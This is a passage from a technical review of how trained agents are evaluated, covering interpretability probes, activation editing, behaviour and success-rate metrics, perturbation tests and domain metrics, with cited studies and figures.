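Gavenski and colleagues argue that saliency maps are subjective and unreliable, because different methods and settings give different maps and researchers do not agree on which is best. They also argue that the maps are hard to interpret, because several conclusions can fit one map. For instance, a bright patch over a pedestrian could come from a policy that brakes for people or from one that responds to any dark upright shape.

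*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when those weights are replaced. Some methods produced different maps, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced much the same maps as before, which mostly traced the edges in the image.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested explanations of Atari agents based on saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and saliency maps had suggested that agents aim for a tunnel through the wall. When the researchers moved the tunnel, the highlighted area of the map did not reliably move with it. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations, but that experiments are needed to test those explanations.

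In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) cite the Atari study as their reason for not using saliency maps. They used probes and interventions instead, and checked the results against the agent's later behaviour.

### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a property of the situation from a network's activations. It scores each possible answer *k* as wₖ · g, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the network, then test it on new ones.

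If the probe is accurate, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. A large probe would be weaker evidence, because it might compute the answer from other information in the activations. Even a simple probe needs a baseline, since the property may be easy to predict from the input. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation and measured how much more accurate the probe trained on the agent's activations was.

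*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) used linear decoders to study memory in a survival game called ForageWorld. The arena is 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the total. It drinks from lakes, avoids predators and eats cows, which can run out in one place. Its reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half. Each episode has a new layout, so the agent has to explore and then find its way back to what it needs.

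The agents had a *recurrent* network, in which 512 units carry activity from one step to the next as a memory. The agents performed much worse without this memory. Their second training objective was to predict their position relative to where they started.

The researchers trained a decoder on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested it on the rest. The decoder could use the activations at a single moment to estimate the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, and it did so better than a baseline that used the agent's average movement. A single decoder worked across many arenas.

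When the researchers trained agents without the position objective, decoding was no better than the baseline, and performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones. This is consistent with the agents using their position to navigate over long distances. However, removing the objective may have changed the trained network in other ways too. A more direct test would be to change the position signal in a trained agent and see where the agent goes.

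The result also limits what the study shows about planning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that planning-like behaviour can emerge in agents without an explicit model of the world. But they could decode an agent's position only when training explicitly required the agent to predict it, not when the agent was trained on reward alone.

### Predicting what an agent will do next

A decoder may be able to predict an agent's future position from its activations even if the agent has no plan. An agent walking steadily east will probably be further east in 50 steps, and a decoder can use that regularity. One way to check for this is to compare predictions from the activations with predictions from recent movement alone.

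*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares how well internal activity predicts turns in real and simulated fruit flies. Earlier recordings had shown that activity in one region of a fly's brain weakly predicts whether it will turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. The researchers trained simulated flies with 20 objectives, such as curiosity, and no external reward, then tried to predict their turns in the same way. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

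| Fly | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Simulated, DIAYN objective | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Simulated, Never Give Up objective | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN rewards an agent for learning skills that are easy to tell apart, and Never Give Up is a curiosity objective. For DIAYN and the real flies, internal activity predicts turns better than recent movement does, by a similar ratio, though this does not show that the activity causes the turns. For Never Give Up, recent movement predicts turns just as well as internal activity, so there is no sign that the agent's activations contain anything extra about the future. It looks like a close match to the real flies only if recent movement is left out of the comparison.

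### Similarity scores between networks

With a probe, the evaluator has to choose in advance what to look for. A similarity score compares two networks as a whole. A common one is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). To calculate the linear version, researchers run the same observations through both networks and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per observation. After subtracting the average of each column, they compute

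CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The networks do not need to have the same number of units.

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) used CKA to compare a normally trained "healthy" agent with agents whose rewards had been distorted. The distortions produced behaviour resembling psychological disorders, though Prasad stresses that these are analogies, not clinical models. The "checking" agent got a bonus for returning to a checkpoint. The "anxious" agent was penalised when a threat was in view, and the "manic" agent was penalised when threats were out of view.

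The CKA similarity to the healthy agent's network was 0.56 for the checking agent, 0.75 for the manic agent and 0.87 for the anxious agent. Prasad concludes that the disorders that most distort what the agent values also change its network the most.

However, a small change in CKA could accompany a large change in behaviour. Healthy agents chose a risky route to a large reward 73% of the time, while the most anxious agents never did. The anxious agents' network was the closest to the healthy one, yet they were the hardest of the three to return to normal. When Prasad removed the distorted rewards and continued training, the checking and manic agents lost their symptoms completely, but the anxious agents still chose the risky route only 20% of the time. This rose to 93% after training that temporarily penalised the safe route.

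CKA scores also need a baseline. Two healthy agents trained from different random starting weights will not have identical activations, so a score of 0.87 is meaningful only when compared with the score for such a pair. The choice of measure matters too, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point to research in which common similarity measures led to inconsistent conclusions.

### Changing the activity of a Sokoban agent

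Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of it. Its network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so they could look for a plan square by square.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

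They then tested whether the agent was using these plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the direction they wanted to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

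Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of levels, and edits to a box's path in 56% to 81%. Random edits of a similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% and 4% to 32%, respectively. The random edits provide a baseline, since any disturbance might change an agent's route. The targeted edits succeeded much more often, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the decoded plan.

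Information that is easy to decode can have little effect on behaviour. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent with the same design and tested several probes on difficult, ordinary levels. They measured each probe's accuracy with the F1 score, which is 100 for perfect predictions, and how often an edit based on the probe changed the agent's action as intended. The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if any reasonable alternative direction worked.

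| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but edits based on it rarely worked. An evaluator who saw only the F1 scores might have concluded that both features were important to the agent's decisions.

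An edit can fail even when the agent uses the information. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) examined the same network channel by channel, where a channel is one type of activation repeated across the board. It found channels that directly represent future moves. Editing the channels for the agent's movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the best-case edits using a probe, so the information had more influence than the probe-based results had suggested.

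Even 53.2% is probably an underestimate, because these channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. This limit on the channels may also help explain why Bush and colleagues had so much success with the agent's path, since in their levels the agent only had to walk to the area with the boxes.

The researchers also tried erasing the plan. When they stopped 59 channels that represent paths from carrying information between moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Using a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

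A successful edit may reveal only part of a mechanism. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), researchers steered a cheese-seeking agent by editing channels that track the cheese's location. The agent's average probability of following the path to a chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven they had identified. Moving the cheese itself raised this probability further, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

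### The taxi model and its map of Manhattan

It can be hard to tell from a network's behaviour what it has learned, as models trained on taxi routes show. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated turn-by-turn routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. Some were trained on shortest paths, some on shortest paths with random variations in street length, and some on random walks.

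The models did very well on the usual tests. Almost 100% of their predicted turns were legal. A linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

Checking whether a model's moves are legal can be a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows. A program that ignores the board and picks any column will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore designed a stricter test for the taxi models. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

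The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional slips did not seem to explain these faults, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate.

Detours then caused the models to fail. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid. This fell to 66% with 1% of turns replaced, and to 6% with 10% replaced. The random-walk model did much better, but only 51% of its routes were valid with 75% of turns replaced. Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had learned the true map.

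In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later reached the opposite conclusion about the random-walk model. They found a distinct pattern of activity for each intersection and could identify 99.6% of intersections from these patterns with at least 90% accuracy. For 89.2% of legal moves, they could also work out which intersection came next.

To test whether the model used this map, they edited its activity to "teleport" the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. In one test, the model chose the correct turn from the new location in 93% of scenes. It never chose that turn without an edit, and chose it in only 8% of scenes when they used the activity pattern for a random intersection.

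The model went wrong because it lost track of the taxi's location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a different one can take over. The model may then choose a turn that would be legal at that other intersection but is impossible where the taxi really is.

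Many of these mistakes do not show up in the model's turns. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so a model that confuses two of them often still makes a legal turn. This is another reason a high rate of legal turns is weak evidence that a model is tracking its position.

Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by strengthening the correct position signal after every move. The share of rides with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The model still made errors, but the improvement shows that losing track of its position was one cause.

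The models trained on shortest paths really did have poor maps:

| Training routes and network | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersections identified | Rides with no illegal turn | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with variations, large network | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
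| Random walks, narrower network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The 12.7% for the shortest-path model is surprisingly low next to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues reported. However, the 91% is the share of all test cases that the probe got right, while the 12.7% is the share of intersections that it identified with at least 90% accuracy. Busy intersections count for more in the 91%, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, the model's high average probe score did not mean that it had a good map.

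### Internal evidence and competence

The taxi models show how internal evidence can help to explain a failure. The shortest-path and random-walk models both handled detours poorly. The shortest-path model had not learned most of the map, while the random-walk model had learned it but could not always keep track of its position. These problems would need different fixes. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the random-walk model might improve with more training on long rides far from the destination.

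The random-walk model has a good map, but it often cannot complete long rides and detours, so it is not competent at a task that includes them. The narrower network in the table has a map no better than the large network's, and by some measures slightly worse, but it navigates better because it loses its place less often. An evaluator who ranked these two networks by their maps alone could choose the worse navigator.

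Internal evidence can also separate agents that look alike on a simple behaviour metric. Some of the simulated flies matched the real flies' average balance of left and right turns but had no comparable internal signal predicting later turns. But a more detailed behaviour metric also separated them in that study, because individual real flies varied widely in how strongly they favoured one side and these simulated flies did not.

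Failing to find something inside a network is especially weak evidence that it is absent. In the 2024 Sokoban study, the researchers looked for a signal representing how good each possible plan was and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent probably does not compare complete plans before choosing. The network might represent plan value in a form their probe could not detect.

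The clearest results come from unusually simple settings. Researchers could compare the taxi model's activity with a complete map of Manhattan's intersections, and Sokoban has a small board with exact rules. Nobody has a full list of the situations that a laundry-folding robot's network should distinguish.

When researchers find a weakness, they can use it to design better tests. The taxi model's position signal is weakest when the model is at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from its destination. This was the case only 0.1% of the time in rides like those used for training, so an evaluator who sampled ordinary rides would almost never see it.

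## Behaviour metrics: return, success, likeness to the teacher and perturbation tests

Behaviour metrics cover only the situations in a test, so they can easily miss rare faults like the taxi model's. Within those situations, they are the most direct evidence of what an agent can do, because they score its own rollouts.

### Return and normalised performance

When they calculate an agent's return, many researchers give later rewards less weight, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

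G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Patterson and colleagues use a maze in which the only reward is one point for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. An agent that reaches the goal in about 15 steps has a return of roughly 0.86, and one that takes 200 steps has roughly 0.13. With γ = 1, both would have a return of 1, so discounting makes the return measure speed as well as success.

A single episode is weak evidence because some starting states are easier than others. Researchers usually report the *average episodic reward* over k episodes:

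AER = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ) / k

Gavenski and colleagues found that k is usually 10 or 100. An agent that scores 100 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest has the same average as one that always scores 50. The standard deviation, which researchers usually report with the average, distinguishes the two.

Raw averages are hard to compare across games, because each game has its own scale. *Normalised performance* puts them on a common scale by comparing the agent with its teacher and with a policy that acts at random:

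P = (AER(agent) − AER(random)) / (AER(teacher) − AER(random))

An agent's normalised score is 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it matches its teacher. The survey shows how much the score depends on the teacher. Suppose that random play earns 0 points in a game, the best possible play earns 100, and an agent earns 75. If its teacher also earns 75, the agent scores 1, even though it is 25 points short of the best possible play. If the teacher earns 100, the same agent scores 0.75. A normalised score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the teacher was.

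Scores above 1 are also ambiguous. An agent that beats its teacher plays well, but it can't have copied the teacher exactly. A higher score is welcome if the demonstrations were only a way to train a good player, but a fault if the aim was to reproduce the teacher's behaviour.

### Success rates and small samples

Evaluators have to define success before they can calculate a success rate. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three of the researchers watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends writing detailed criteria before testing and having someone other than the writer apply them, because that person is more likely to notice gaps.

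Trials on physical robots are slow, so many success rates come from very few of them. Statisticians often use the *Wilson interval* to show which true success rates are compatible with a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the robot could still be one that fails more often than it succeeds. With 70 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%.

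Comparing two policies is harder still, because both success rates are uncertain. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested policies that flip a pancake and put it on a plate. One succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming that every success rate was equally likely before the trials, they calculated an 11% probability that the second policy was better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, there would be almost no doubt that the first was better, so readers need the number of trials as well as the percentages to judge a comparison.

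These calculations also assume that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions that matter. The same researchers tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements of the shirt, and the policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. An evaluator who happened to test one policy on easy arrangements and the other on hard ones could have made either policy look much better than the other.

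Test conditions can also change without anyone noticing. After the laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested the first shirt-folding policy from four of the starting arrangements. It failed all 8 trials, although it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 from the same arrangements. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise evaluators to match starting arrangements with image overlays and to alternate between policies within a session, without knowing which one is running.

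### Distance from the teacher and human judgement

When the aim is to reproduce a teacher's behaviour, evaluators can measure how far the agent's path is from the teacher's. A general formula is

d = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where x and y are matching values from the two paths, such as positions at each time step. Setting p = 2 gives the ordinary straight-line distance, and p = 1 adds up the differences along each axis. For probabilities, researchers often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical.

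An early difference can inflate these distances. If a robot arm starts half a second late and then copies the teacher's movement perfectly, its position differs from the teacher's at almost every time step. Gavenski and colleagues point out that a full correction would require knowing what the teacher would have done after every possible departure from its path. An evaluator can find this out when the teacher is a program that can run from any state, but human recordings cover only the paths people took.

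People can often recognise a good imitation that a distance formula would penalise. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave robots a video of a person doing a task and asked human evaluators to judge the results. Each evaluator watched the person's video beside rollouts from two unnamed models on the same task and scene. They marked each rollout as a success, a partial success or a failure, rated the imitation from 0 to 10, and chose the better rollout. Hiding the models' names prevents favouritism, but each comparison had only one evaluator, so the results are reliable only when averaged over many comparisons.

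### Replayed actions and Block's lookup table

A policy that has learned very little can still get a high return. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the agent has to rock the car back and forth to build momentum. The agent loses a point per step until the car reaches the top. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, recorded the actions from one expert episode and replayed them in 100 new episodes, ignoring where the car was. The average return was −104.87, which is better than the −110 at which researchers consider MountainCar solved.

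Replay works because the episodes are so alike. The valley is about 1.8 units wide, and across 100,000 new starting states, the nearest state in the training data differed by only about 0.002 on average.

The researchers then tried Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward. At each step, their policy found the most similar state in the expert's recordings and copied the action taken there. It earned 3,530 points, against the expert's 3,536. This policy responds to what it observes, and copying from similar cases is a legitimate way to act, but the result shows that an agent can nearly match the expert's score in Hopper without generalising much beyond the recordings.

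The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of such a policy in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The programmers of his machine have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of, say, an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the current one and types the next line. It would pass the test, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own because it only looks up replies. On this view, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

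Nobody could build the machine, because there are far more possible conversations than atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted this but replied that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. The size of the table still matters a great deal to an evaluator. Success in a long, open-ended conversation is good evidence of general ability because no practical table could cover it. A single recording is enough to succeed in MountainCar, so success there is weak evidence.

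Wider testing, such as starting the car halfway up the hill, would expose the replayed MountainCar recording. Block's machine responds sensibly to everything the test allows, so an evaluator could expose it only by looking inside. It is competent at an hour-long conversation, whether or not it is intelligent. The recording is competent at MountainCar only if the task is limited to a narrow range of starts.

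### New mazes in Labyrinth

Gavenski and Rodrigues built a benchmark called Labyrinth, in which an agent should not be able to succeed just by replaying a recording. The agent sees a picture of a maze and moves one square at a time towards a goal. The software checks that no maze appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. It can also calculate the best action in every square, so researchers can see where an agent goes wrong.

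Six imitation learning methods were trained on 100 five-by-five mazes, then tested on those mazes and on two sets of 100 new ones. The best method was IUPE, which learns from the teacher's states without being given its actions.

| Method | Training mazes | New mazes (validation) | New mazes (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUPE | 75% | 21% | 5% |
| Behavioural cloning | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| Behavioural cloning, trained ten times as long | 100% | 41% | 34% |
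| Behavioural cloning, better image encoder | 100% | 56% | 53% |

The other four methods solved at most 9% of the validation mazes and 4% of the test mazes. An evaluator who tested IUPE only on the training mazes would have greatly overestimated its ability to solve new ones.

The last two rows came from a follow-up experiment with behavioural cloning. Training for longer raised its success on the test mazes from 2% to 34%, and a stronger image-processing network (ResNet-18) raised it to 53%. So the low scores in the first experiment were partly due to the network and the length of training, and they are weaker evidence of what imitation learning can achieve.

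Gavenski and Rodrigues still conclude that the improved agent had not learned to navigate, because it solved every training maze but only 53% of the new ones. In their first experiment, a network's activations for a new maze were often most similar to those for training images with the same arrangement of walls around the agent, which suggests that the agents were matching local patterns of walls. However, an agent that only replayed whole routes would be expected to solve far fewer new mazes, so the improved agent had generalised to some extent.

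The extent is hard to judge because the mazes are similar. They all start in the lower-left corner and end in the upper-right, so most correct moves are "up" or "right", and small mazes can share whole routes even when their walls differ. Running the nearest-state policy from Hopper on the same mazes would help show how much of the 53% is due to this overlap.

### When a metric identifies a property

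Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give a formal account of why equal scores can be misleading. Let M be a metric, and let φ be a property of a policy that the evaluator cares about, such as its strategy. M does not *identify* φ if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂)

In MountainCar, a replayed recording of actions and a policy that reacts to the car's speed can both have an average return of about −105, so an evaluator cannot tell from average return whether a policy responds to its observations. The evaluator needs a test that always gives different results for policies that respond to their observations and policies that do not.

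Cherep and colleagues cite an experiment by Seyde and colleagues (2021) that restricted the policies of simulated robots to running each motor at full power in either direction or switching it off. On standard benchmarks, these policies earned as much return as ordinary ones with fine control. Such abrupt commands could damage a physical robot, but the return does not reflect this risk.

Cherep and colleagues argue that reporting several outcomes instead of one doesn't remove the problem, because two policies can match on every outcome and still use different strategies. Adding a metric helps only if it measures the relevant difference, so the evaluator has to know what that difference is before choosing the metric.

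No finite test can identify general competence among all conceivable policies, because someone could always write a lookup table that gives the right actions only in the tested situations. A finite test may still identify general competence among the policies that a particular training procedure could plausibly produce. For example, a network trained on one set of mazes is very unlikely to contain the solutions to unrelated mazes by chance.

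A metric can also be useful without identifying a property. If most policies with a high return also respond to their observations, a high return is some evidence that a new policy does too. Identification matters most when an evaluator has a specific reason to suspect a policy got its score in the wrong way.

### Perturbation tests

A *perturbation test* changes only one feature of the environment and checks how the agent's behaviour changes. It is most informative when two possible explanations for a good score predict different actions after the change.

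The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. Each level has a new layout, but in training the coin was always at the far right end. An agent that had learned to get the coin would therefore behave identically to one that had learned to run to the end, and would earn the same return. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin to random places in the level. The agent often ran past it and carried on to the end.

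The return fell in these tests, but the drop alone would not have explained the failure, because an agent that could no longer jump would also have missed the coin. The agent's paths showed that it still got past the obstacles but headed for the wrong place. Perturbation tests are therefore more useful when the evaluator records what the agent does as well as whether it succeeds.

CoinRun already tested agents on unfamiliar layouts, as Labyrinth does with mazes, but this did not reveal the problem because every layout had the coin at the end. A test can vary many features of a task without varying the one that would distinguish two explanations of the agent's behaviour.

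The agent does well on levels that end with a coin, but it is not competent at the broader task of collecting coins wherever they are. If the task covers only levels that end with a coin, the test shows how the agent would behave outside that range.

*The Imitator Game* tests a robot in scenes that differ increasingly from the one in a person's video. At the lowest level, L0, the two scenes match. This is the only level at which copying the person's movements would work. At L1 the objects are in different places, and at L2 they are replaced by others of the same kind. At L3 the robot has to achieve the same purpose with a different kind of object, for example by filling a cup from a tap when the person used a teapot.

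Zhou and colleagues adapted four models to new tasks with ten paired demonstrations per task and tested them on a physical robot. The average success rate was 42% at L0 and L1, 39% at L2 and 29% at L3. They conclude that using a different kind of object is the main barrier.

Most of that drop comes from one model, XSkill, which fell from 56% at L2 to 29% at L3. The other three averaged 33% at L2 and 29% at L3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. XSkill was by far the best model at the first three levels but about the same as the others at the fourth. An evaluator who used only familiar objects would have overestimated its advantage.

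Failing to respond to observations is not always a weakness. Cherep and colleagues also describe work by Raffin and colleagues (2023), in which a simple program moved the joints of simulated walking robots in a fixed rhythm, without using any sensors. The program was competitive with trained policies on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added sensor noise, the trained policies got much worse, while the program was unaffected. A different perturbation, such as an obstacle in the robot's path, would probably favour the policies that use their sensors.

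### Sub-goals, smoothness and collisions

Success rate treats all failures alike, so researchers often divide a task into steps and record which ones the robot completes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues did this with a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no questions that the evaluator answers during each trial. A third pancake policy, C, succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, which makes it look almost useless. The rubric showed where it went wrong:

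| Step | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms picked up their spatulas | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Picked up the pancake | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Completed the task | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |

Policy C flipped the pancake every time but nearly always failed at the next step, lifting it. A researcher would know to work on that step, perhaps by collecting more demonstrations of it.

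Policies with similar success rates can also fail in different ways. In another test, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the second in 14 of 20. Six of the first policy's seven failures involved failing to grasp the bar or dropping it. The second policy picked up the bar every time but failed to put it on the tray in six trials.

Some checks can be automatic. For a task in which an arm pushes a bowl, the researchers wrote a rule that the gripper must stay above a certain height whenever it touches something. A program then calculated how close each rollout came to breaking the rule. Rollouts in which the arm never touched the bowl scored best, at around 80, because an arm that touches nothing cannot break the rule. Rollouts in which it made contact scored around 0. Ranking policies by this score alone would therefore have favoured the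 one that most often missed the bowl.

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) compared six policies on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots, such as lifting a tray and packing a box. It recorded success and 13 other metrics, including progress through the task, path length, collisions, dropped objects and *jerk* (how abruptly acceleration changes). The policy with the highest success rate in a task was best in only 34 of the 104 comparisons on the other metrics (13 per task).

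Picking one of the six policies at random would give the best result in about 17 of the 104, so success carries some information about the other metrics, but it leaves out a lot. In the box-packing task, π₀.₅ and ACT, two of the designs that Cowling also tested, succeeded in 54% and 48% of trials, a difference well within the margin of error. ACT's hands travelled 1.7 metres on average, while π₀.₅'s travelled 4.6 metres with four times as much jerk. In a block-stacking task, two policies succeeded in 4% and 6% of trials, but the first knocked parts of the robot against each other 23.6 times per episode and the second twice.

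A better score for path length or smoothness doesn't always mean better control. ACT moved more smoothly than the human demonstrators in all eight tasks, although the demonstrations were all successful and most of ACT's attempts failed. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in smoothness to the remote-control equipment, which makes people's movements jerky. Cowling's idle robots would have scored perfectly on both metrics, because an arm that never moves has no jerk and the shortest possible path. Path length and smoothness are easiest to interpret when evaluators compare only successful rollouts, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues did with the energy bar.

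Some of the 13 metrics also overlap. The three measures of path length had rank correlations of at least 0.95 with each other, so doing better on all three is little more evidence for a policy than doing better on one. Success rate varied more between policies, relative to its average, than any other metric. It is still the best single metric for telling these policies apart, and the finer metrics are most useful for explaining a failure or choosing between policies with similar success rates.

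### Human likeness and usefulness for training

Robots that work around people often train with simulated people, because practising with real ones is slow and can be dangerous. Researchers usually choose the simulation that behaves most like the people in recorded data. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether this leads to better robots. It scores the simulated people rather than the robots that learn from them, but it directly tests whether a likeness metric is useful for anything beyond measuring likeness.

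The researchers built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. They used several metrics to score how closely each model matched real recordings, then trained robot policies with each model as the partner. They tested every policy with every type of partner in its task. For each metric, they calculated a *regret*, which is 0 if the metric's top-ranked model produced the best robot policy and 1 if it produced the worst.

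No metric was reliable across both tasks and all the movement representations tested. One metric used the average KL divergence to compare the distributions of simple features, such as speed and acceleration. Choosing a training partner by this metric gave the best partner for driving (regret 0) and the worst for handovers (regret 1).

The driving model that this metric ranked as most human crashed in 63% of its runs and left the road in 75%. Comparing each feature separately does not detect a model that drives at each speed about as often as people do but at the wrong moments. Robots trained with the top-ranked model nevertheless performed best overall. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners may make a robot more robust, provided their behaviour is not completely chaotic. Two models that accelerated and steered at random crashed even more often and were poor training partners.

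The scoring method may have contributed to this result. The researchers averaged each robot's reward over all eight types of driver, five of which crashed in more than 40% of runs. A robot that had practised with reckless drivers therefore had an advantage, which might be smaller on a real motorway. The study was also entirely in simulation, so it did not test how the robots would perform with real people.

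However, averaging cannot explain the results with individual partners. IDM, a standard set of rules for following the car ahead, was one of the most realistic driving models and almost never crashed. When IDM controlled the other cars in the test, the robot trained with IDM earned an average reward of 26.9. Robots trained with five of the other models earned higher average rewards, including three whose training partners crashed in more than 40% of runs.

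## Domain metrics: results that matter in the field of use

Domain metrics measure results such as collisions on a road or infections in a town. Sometimes the metric is also the reward that the agent learns to increase, as in a game that gives one point per coin. Often, though, the designer has to invent a reward to represent several results, and an agent can then earn a high reward while doing badly on one of them.

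### Attacks on a computer network

In automated network defence, an agent monitors a network of computers, called hosts, and decides when to scan, block or restore them. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) give an example of a typical reward, in which the agent loses 2 points when an attacker compromises a host, loses 1 point for restoring a host, and gains 0.1 for leaving the network alone. A return of about −10 could therefore come from an agent that lets attackers compromise five hosts or from one that restores ten hosts nobody has attacked. The penalty for a compromise is also the same for an office laptop as for a server that the whole organisation depends on.

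Hicks and colleagues recommend that evaluators also record how often attackers hit hosts, which hosts they hit and what kind of attack they use. The simulator has this information even when the agent receives only partial alerts. The recommendations come from a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, so they are based on experience rather than an experiment.

Counts of attacks do not measure how much a defence interferes with normal use. An agent could stop most attacks by cutting the hosts off from each other, but this would also stop everyone's work. The paper therefore advises adding simulated ordinary users to measure how much normal traffic the agent disrupts.

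### Infections in a simulated town

*Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025) compared reward with a domain metric in a simulated epidemic. The simulation covered 100 days in a town of 1,000 people. Each week, an agent chose when to start lockdowns and vaccination drives and how long to continue them.

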